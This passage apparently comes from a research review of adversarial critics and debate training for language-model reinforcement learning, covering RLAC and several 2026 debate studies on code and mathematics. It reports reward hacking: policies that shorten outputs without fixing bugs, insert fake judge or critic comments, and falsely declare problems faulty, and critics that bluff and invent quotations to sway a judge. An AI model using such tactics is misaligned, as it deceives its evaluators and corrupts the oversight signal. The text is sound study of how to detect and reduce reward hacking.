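Here x is the policy's program, c is the requirement the critic chose to check, and R is 1 if the program meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't.

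A reliable validator removes most of the harm from false alarms, because an unfounded objection no longer lowers the policy's reward. Fixing a flaw then raises the expected reward as long as the critic catches anything. But a flawed program still gets the full reward whenever the critic checks the wrong thing and misses the flaw.

*RLAC* compared a critic that trained alongside the policy with a frozen one. Over three rounds of training on programming problems, the share of proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for the frozen critic, but stayed above 39% for the trained one. The policy trained against the frozen critic also improved less, from 91.5% to 92.1% on the HumanEval benchmark, while the policy trained against the updated critic reached 93.3%. The frozen critic was therefore finding fewer errors even though its policy was probably the worse one, so better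 code is unlikely to explain the difference. The paper also reports that the frozen critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, and that the policy avoided them by simplifying or shortening its programs without fixing the bugs.

This is unusually direct evidence that a frozen code critic becomes less effective as a policy trains against it, but the evidence is thin. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the difference between the two policies is two problems.

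In a second experiment, the policy wrote short biographies and the critic picked out doubtful facts. The results show how a policy can do well against a frozen critic by stating fewer facts. A 4-billion-parameter model trained against a frozen critic stated facts with 82.5% accuracy, slightly better than the 81.7% of a model whose critic kept learning. But it gave an average of only 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the other model gave 21.6. Continuing to train the critic doesn't help if the labels are worthless. When the developers replaced the validator's answers with random ones, accuracy fell to 60.7%, slightly below its level before training.

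On a set of programming benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with *RLAC* averaged 53.2%, compared with 52.3% for one trained on the results of all available tests. *RLAC* ran about 192,000 tests during training, and the other method ran 7.86 million. A third model, trained against a frozen reward model, averaged 49.1%, below the untrained model's 50.8%.

### An opponent that has to convince a judge

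Some objections can't be checked simply. If a critic argues that a program will be hard to maintain, for example, running the program won't show whether the critic is right. In debate training, a judge reads the policy's answer and the critic's objection and decides which to believe.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this method at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.) The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but not to compute the reward. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level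 and soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

A single model played both the policy and the critic, with different instructions for each role. The policy wrote a solution, and the critic replied with a short objection. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and the critic's reward was the share that it was incorrect. Both roles trained at the same time, so the critic could adapt as the policy changed. In the comparison runs, there was no critic, and the judge voted eight times on the solution alone.

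| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | accuracy falls while reward rises |
| Judge with a co-trained critic | 74.7% | accuracy stays near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | accuracy levels off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. That difference is only two percentage points, and it comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with true answers. The more useful result is that accuracy did not fall afterwards, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

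In the runs without a critic, averaging eight votes did not prevent the decline, because all eight came from the same judge and shared its weaknesses.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepted. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejected. The coefficient falls if the judge accepts more wrong answers or rejects more right ones. It fell steadily when the policy trained alone, but stayed high for much longer when a critic trained alongside the policy.

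The policy without a critic learned to insert text made to look like comments by the judge or a critic. This text appeared in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of the training and in nearly all of them after 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems faulty. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy with a critic did not learn to fake these comments, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty.

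Exploits of this kind are easy to reuse. When the researchers trained the policy on only a fifth of the problems, its skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics. They suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while each mathematical problem requires different reasoning.

### Policies told to answer wrongly

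In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the policy to give wrong final answers. At first it did, and it sometimes mentioned the instruction in its solution. With or without a critic, training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as a policy with normal instructions. By the end, its solutions looked the same as the normal policy's. Apparently, the policy could earn reward more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer.

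In runs where they had weakened the judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead it. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts became less reliable, but the policy's accuracy improved by about as much as before.

These results show that a reward can override an instruction to produce flawed work, but not that it would override a tendency from earlier training. The researchers call their test relatively mild. The result also depends on the judge favouring correct answers at the start. The reward would do much less to correct a policy that began by writing flaws if the critic's false-alarm rate were close to its catch rate, as it was for several of the vulnerability detectors that Sun and colleagues tested.

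### How the critic exploited the judge

In debate, the critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In preliminary runs with no limit on length, the critic's objections grew much longer, the judge sided with the critic on almost every problem, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. When the judge rejects nearly everything, correct solutions earn the policy little more reward than incorrect ones. An unrestrained critic can thus raise the judge's false-alarm rate, whereas a policy that trains alone against a judge tends to raise the judge's miss rate.

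Kenton and colleagues prevented the collapse by limiting objections to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that without some such restriction, debate training leads to exploitation of the judge by default. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

The limit also did not make the critic honest. A summary by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describes objections full of bold type and capital letters that insisted on catastrophic flaws. Training produced this behaviour both when the critic was told to confirm correct solutions and when it was told to make the strongest case against every solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the policy's first answer, so the critic's rhetoric would do harm only if it distorted the reward.

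Several alternatives failed. Preliminary debates with frozen critics did no better than training with the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. The researchers take this as a sign that the critic must train alongside the policy. Allowing draws did not help either. Without a critic, asking the judge to choose between two solutions led the policy to exploit the judge faster, and making the policy write in numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

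The judge seems to have limited what the critic could achieve. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers trained it on true answers, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that they rarely changed.

They also tested a weaker judge, which had no hidden reasoning and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. Against this judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations, and the judge's reliability fell faster than the standard judge's. Letting the policy answer the critic's objections brought its accuracy almost back to the level it had reached with the standard judge and a critic. A rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge.

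The experiment covers only mathematics, and the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. If the judge noticed a faulty step, it might still have to solve the problem itself, because faulty reasoning can lead to a correct answer. For code, one confirmed bug proves a program flawed, which could make debate easier. But a program has no single final answer to compare, and a flaw may matter only in circumstances that neither the critic nor the judge considers. Debate also made training less efficient. Keeping it stable required lowering the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions.

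### A less favourable result, and the evidence on code

*RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The policy became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that this policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, could solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, the policy and the critic both had more to learn.

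Both groups found that debate raised accuracy, and both saw the critic exploit the judge. They disagree mainly on whether the judge stays reliable during training. Kenton and colleagues kept it reliable for much longer, but only after limiting the length of the critic's output and adjusting the training to balance the two sides. A developer who copied the general idea without those adjustments could get a result more like that of Wells and colleagues.

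Neither group trained a policy on code. Gould, Martin and colleagues came closer in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), where they selected among up to 20 candidate programs for each of ten programming questions. When they selected the programs that the judge liked best, the judge approved more of them but fewer were correct. Adding a critic's objection before the judge decided removed this effect and raised accuracy. Also selecting the critic's best objections brought only small further gains that were not statistically significant. Choosing among 20 candidates is much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through training.

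A critic can also be too weak to help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate on code and logic tasks improved the judge's verdicts only if the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of the improvement came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made little difference. Before training, a developer can compare the critic with the judge by giving both the same programs with known flaws. As training continues, the developer would need to repeat the comparison on the policy's recent programs, because a critic that was better than the judge on early programs may not be better on later ones.
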